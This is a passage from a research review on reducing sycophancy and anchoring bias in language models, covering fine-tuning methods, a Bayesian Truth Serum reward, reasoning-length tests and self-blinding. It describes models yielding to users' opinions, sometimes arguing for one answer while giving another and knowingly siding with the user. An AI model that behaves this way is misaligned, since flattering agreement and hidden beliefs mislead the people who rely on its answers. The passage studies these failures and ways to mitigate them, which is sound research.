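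Despite their names, neither method teaches a model how much weight an opinion deserves. The Bayesian calculation leaves out the opinion, so the training targets give every opinion zero weight, as in consistency training. The table shows the shifts in log-odds for Llama 3.2 1B, the only model trained.

| Measurement | Original | BayesSFT | BayesDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| One estimate: shift toward a third party | −0.04 | 0.66 | 0.29 |
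| One estimate: further shift toward the user | 1.16 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| One estimate: total shift toward the user | 1.16 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Five samples: shift toward a third party | 0.17 | 0.56 | 0.18 |
| Five samples: further shift toward the user | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Five samples: total shift toward the user | 0.51 | 0.77 | 0.34 |

Both methods significantly reduced Bayesian error, with and without an opinion in the prompt. BayesSFT also removed most of the user's extra influence, but the model began to follow third parties, even though the training targets did not encourage this. When the researchers sampled five estimates per question, the user's total influence rose. The model had learned to treat users and third parties more alike, but had not learned to discount both.

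If models use the same inference for numbers and opinions, BayesDPO should reduce the influence of a user's guess about a lion's pregnancy, and BayesSFT should increase the influence of a figure from someone else. No one has published a test of either prediction. Qiu and colleagues, whose work Atwell and colleagues cite, came closer to teaching models the right weight to give evidence by training them on the predictions of an ideal Bayesian. The benefits seemed to extend beyond the training task.

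### Learning when to be persuaded

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, trained models on examples of both good and bad persuasion. They had two small models debate trivia questions. At each turn, the model whose turn it was wrote several alternative replies. As a persuader it argued from logic, emotion or credibility, and as a listener it followed an instruction to be either receptive or resistant. Each reply then received a score,

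score = 1 if its answer is right, otherwise 0, + the scores of all the replies that follow from it.

A reply that leads the debate toward the right answer therefore scores well even if it only says "I disagree". The researchers paired replies that gave different answers and used preference optimization to train the model toward the higher-scoring reply. They balanced the pairs so that training rewarded accepting corrections as often as resisting errors.

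For comparison, they also trained models only to accept or only to resist. The table gives Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy on new debates, in percent.

| Training | When the other speaker is wrong | When the other speaker is right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5 | 61.5 | 58.0 |
| Accept only | 41.7 | 66.2 | 54.0 |
| Resist only | 50.7 | 13.7 | 32.2 |
| Balanced | 80.4 | 68.7 | 74.6 |

Resist-only training nearly destroyed the 70B model's ability to accept a correction. It also failed to improve the model's resistance, partly because some training runs produced a model that refused to answer, though it did improve resistance in two smaller models. Balanced training made the 70B model better at both, a selectivity that most consistency training fails to produce. It also stopped the model from backing down when the user asked "Are you sure?", a challenge that had cut its accuracy from 73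 to 40 percent before training.

Balanced training seems to work through the model's certainty about the answers rather than its trust in the speaker. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues could predict with 96 percent accuracy when the trained Llama-3.1-8B would change its answer, using the probabilities it gave to its current answer and to the proposed one. It switched when the proposed answer seemed more plausible to it, and how confident the speaker sounded made no significant difference. The model had little chance to learn about sources, because the debates included no information about how reliable each speaker was.

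A model that checks a proposed answer against its own knowledge should also resist an implausible anchor. Almost every theory predicts this, so less anchoring after balanced training would not show that anchoring and sycophancy come from the same inference. A better test would use questions where the model has no idea of the answer, because then only a change in how much it trusts the source could weaken the anchor.

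### Rewarding surprisingly common answers

Balanced training requires questions with known answers. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, avoid this with the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring rule that Dražen Prelec published in 2004 to encourage honest answers in surveys where nobody can check them. They have a model answer the same true-or-false question 64 times, with the user's opinion in the prompt. Each response also predicts what percentage of people would say "true". A response earns

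ln(actual share giving its answer / average predicted share) − a penalty for an inaccurate prediction,

where the average is a geometric mean and the actual share comes from the 64 responses. If 60 percent say "true" and every response predicted 50 percent, "true" earns ln(0.6 / 0.5), or 0.18, and "false" earns ln(0.4 / 0.5), or −0.22. Each response also loses 0.02 for its prediction.

The rule favors honesty because an honest answer is evidence of how the rest of the group will answer. A response that reaches "true" should therefore predict a larger share of "true" answers than one that reaches "false". Averaging these predictions tends to understate how common a sincere answer is. Mytsyk and colleagues prove that in a large group, a response that repeats the user's view regardless of what the model believes receives a lower average reward than an honest one, but they do not prove that training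 on this reward reduces sycophancy.

The proof assumes that sycophancy changes the model's answer but not its belief. With probability λ a response repeats the user's view, and otherwise it reports what the model believes:

share giving the user's answer = (1 − λ) × share that believe it + λ.

If 30 percent of responses would honestly say "true", the user says "true", and λ is 0.5, then 65 percent say "true". But the share would also be 65 percent if the model had treated the user's opinion as evidence and changed its belief. Every response would then be honest, and the rule would have nothing to penalize. The assumption rules out this use of the user's opinion as evidence, which could be what sycophancy and anchoring have in common.

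Training on this reward reduced the share of answers that changed with the user's opinion from 23 to 4 percent in SmolLM3-3B, and raised accuracy under pressure from 80 to 93 percent. This may mean the model had been hiding its belief, and some of its replies do argue for one answer and then give the other. But the scoring rule may not be the cause of the improvement. Rewarding only accurate predictions, regardless of the answer the response gives, still reduced the share by 14 percentage points, compared with 19 for the full reward. A related rule with stronger theoretical guarantees did not reduce it significantly, while one with weaker guarantees did. In three of the four other models tested with an ordinary prompt, the share rose by 1 to 3 points. The researchers ran each experiment once, with 100 test questions.

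This method acts on what the model reports, not on its trust, certainty or computation. If an anchor changes the model's belief, the reward does not train the model to resist the anchor. If a model stopped agreeing with users after this training but still moved its estimates toward a slot machine's number, that would be evidence for two separate problems. If anchoring disappeared too, at least some of it was probably in what the model reported rather than in what it believed.

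### More thinking against anchors

Research on reducing anchoring has focused on prompts and reasoning. Huang and colleagues used their fjord and pelican questions to test several remedies on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They counted a question as anchored if the number's effect on the answer was statistically significant and above a set size. The table gives the percentage of anchored questions, separately for those with a higher-or-lower comparison and those with an irrelevant number.

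| Remedy | Llama, higher or lower | Llama, irrelevant | Qwen, higher or lower | Qwen, irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.3 | 29.0 | 43.3 | 35.0 |
| Request to think carefully | 38.3 | 34.3 | 46.7 | 37.5 |
| Helpful background facts | 43.3 | 62.2 | 38.3 | 42.5 |
| Extra turn to improve the answer | 36.7 | 41.0 | 55.0 | 37.5 |
| Fine-tuning on unbiased conversations | 38.3 | 25.0 | 43.3 | 27.5 |
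| Two-phase reasoning | 19.0 | 33.3 | 34.5 | 50.0 |

In two-phase reasoning, the model first sets a standard for judging the question and then uses it to answer. This halved the share of higher-or-lower questions with anchored answers in Llama, but when the numbers were irrelevant, the share rose in both models. If the method taught a model to check whether a source was reliable, it should have worked best on these irrelevant numbers, which came from a slot machine.

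The scores for irrelevant numbers are less reliable than the others because they measure the size of any change in the answer, whether or not the answer moves toward the number. A remedy that makes answers more variable can therefore appear to increase anchoring. This may be why background facts more than doubled Llama's score, even though they should make a model more certain and so harder to influence.

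Fine-tuning on unbiased conversations is the anchoring remedy closest to consistency training. It slightly reduced the effect of irrelevant numbers but did not reduce the effect of higher-or-lower questions. Consistency training usually works much better than this against suggested answers, but the whole anchoring dataset has only 100 questions, so the models had few examples to learn from.

Huang and colleagues also found the least anchoring in two large reasoning models, Qwen3-235B (22 percent of questions) and DeepSeek-R1 (25 percent), but GPT-4o was close behind at 27 percent. These models differ in much more than how long they reason before answering. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) made a better-controlled comparison of reasoning models with similar models that answer directly. Across 30 management scenarios that tested six biases, the reasoning models were no less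 biased.

Kraishan also varied the limit on thinking from 0 to 8,192 tokens (pieces of words) and recorded how many the models used. Claude Haiku 4.5 used up to 620 on average, GPT-5.1 used about 117 at every limit above zero, and DeepSeek-R1 and a Qwen3 model largely ignored the limits. Anchoring appeared in all seven models and averaged 16 percent of the width of the answer scale. It did not reliably decline as the models used more thinking tokens.

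This counts against the idea that models anchor because they stop adjusting too early, at least up to about 3,400 tokens, the end of the range tested. Anchoring and sycophancy could still come from a shared inference, since thinking longer about a question need not change how much the model trusts a speaker. If they do, longer reasoning alone should not reduce sycophancy much either. Consistent with this, Avena and colleagues found that it gave no clear protection against a user's wrong answer.

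A one-line instruction did slightly better than more thinking. When Kraishan told the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering, anchoring fell on all five questions that tested it and in five of the seven models. The average drop was 1.5 percent of the scale, about a tenth of the effect, and with five questions it was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057). If the drop is real, restating the numbers may prompt the model to consider whether they are relevant. Simple copying would not explain the drop, because repeating a number should increase its influence. If restating does make the model consider relevance, restating the user's claims before answering should also weaken sycophancy.

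### Asking for several estimates

Asking for five weighted estimates instead of one weakened the influence of a random number in Qwen3-8B but strengthened it in gpt-oss-120b. In Jhang's experiment on everyday decisions, the same format reduced the independent adviser's influence in gpt-oss-120b and in both settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash. A general reduction in trust would not explain the gpt-oss-120b results, because it would have weakened the influence of both the random number and the informed advice. This comparison is only descriptive and is between estimates of quantities and judgments of probability.

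*Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) tested whether models respond differently to information when it is presented as a speaker's claim. Models judged how probable a statement was, then received relevant information introduced by either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". In 13 of 15 model configurations, the hearsay wording reduced movement in the right direction by 2 to 9 percentage points. Some of the reduction came from models moving in the wrong direction more often, whereas a Bayesian listener who merely doubted the speaker would only move less.

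Asking for five estimates made extreme answers less common in all 15 configurations. Its effect on how far models moved in the right direction ranged from a loss of 13.7 points to a gain of 0.5. In a locally run Qwen3-8B, the loss was 6.7 points on half of the questions, so the format reduced this model's response to relevant information as well as to a random number. The format probably acts on how a model turns its judgment into a number, since averaging several estimates softens extreme answers whatever caused them. A shared inference gives no clear basis for predicting that.

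### Has anyone tested one remedy on both effects?

No published study appears to have tested a remedy for anchoring on users' false claims. The hearsay experiment comes closest, but its speaker was anonymous, and there was no correct amount for the models to shift their answers. Instructions are often too specific to transfer between anchoring and sycophancy. For example, a prompt from *SWAY* (2026) includes the line "Do not let the user's premise influence your final answer", which does not obviously apply to an anchor from a slot machine.

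Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B could not reliably ignore information on request. In decisions such as whether to approve a loan, mentioning the person's race and gender changed GPT-4.1's log-odds of answering "yes" by 3.85 on average. When the researchers asked it to answer as if it didn't know these facts, the gap from its answers without them grew to 9.24. They then had the model send the question, without the biasing details, to a fresh copy of itself and use the copy's answer in making its own decision. This brought its decisions much closer to those it made without the details, and greatly reduced sycophancy.

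The same method could remove either a slot machine's number or a user's opinion from the prompt given to the blind copy. It would work on both even if anchoring and sycophancy had nothing in common, because the copy sees neither the number nor the opinion. It also withholds useful evidence, so the original model still has to work out how far to depart from the blind answer. In a minority of cases, the models overrode their blind copy in the user's favor. Christian and Mazor call this knowing sycophancy, though a model that treated the user's opinion as evidence would also depart from the blind answer. To distinguish sycophancy from weighing evidence, researchers could show the model its blind estimate of 110 days for a lion's pregnancy, and then "160" from a slot machine, a user or a zoologist. A model that weighed evidence would keep its estimate when the number came from the slot machine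 and change it most when the number came from the zoologist.
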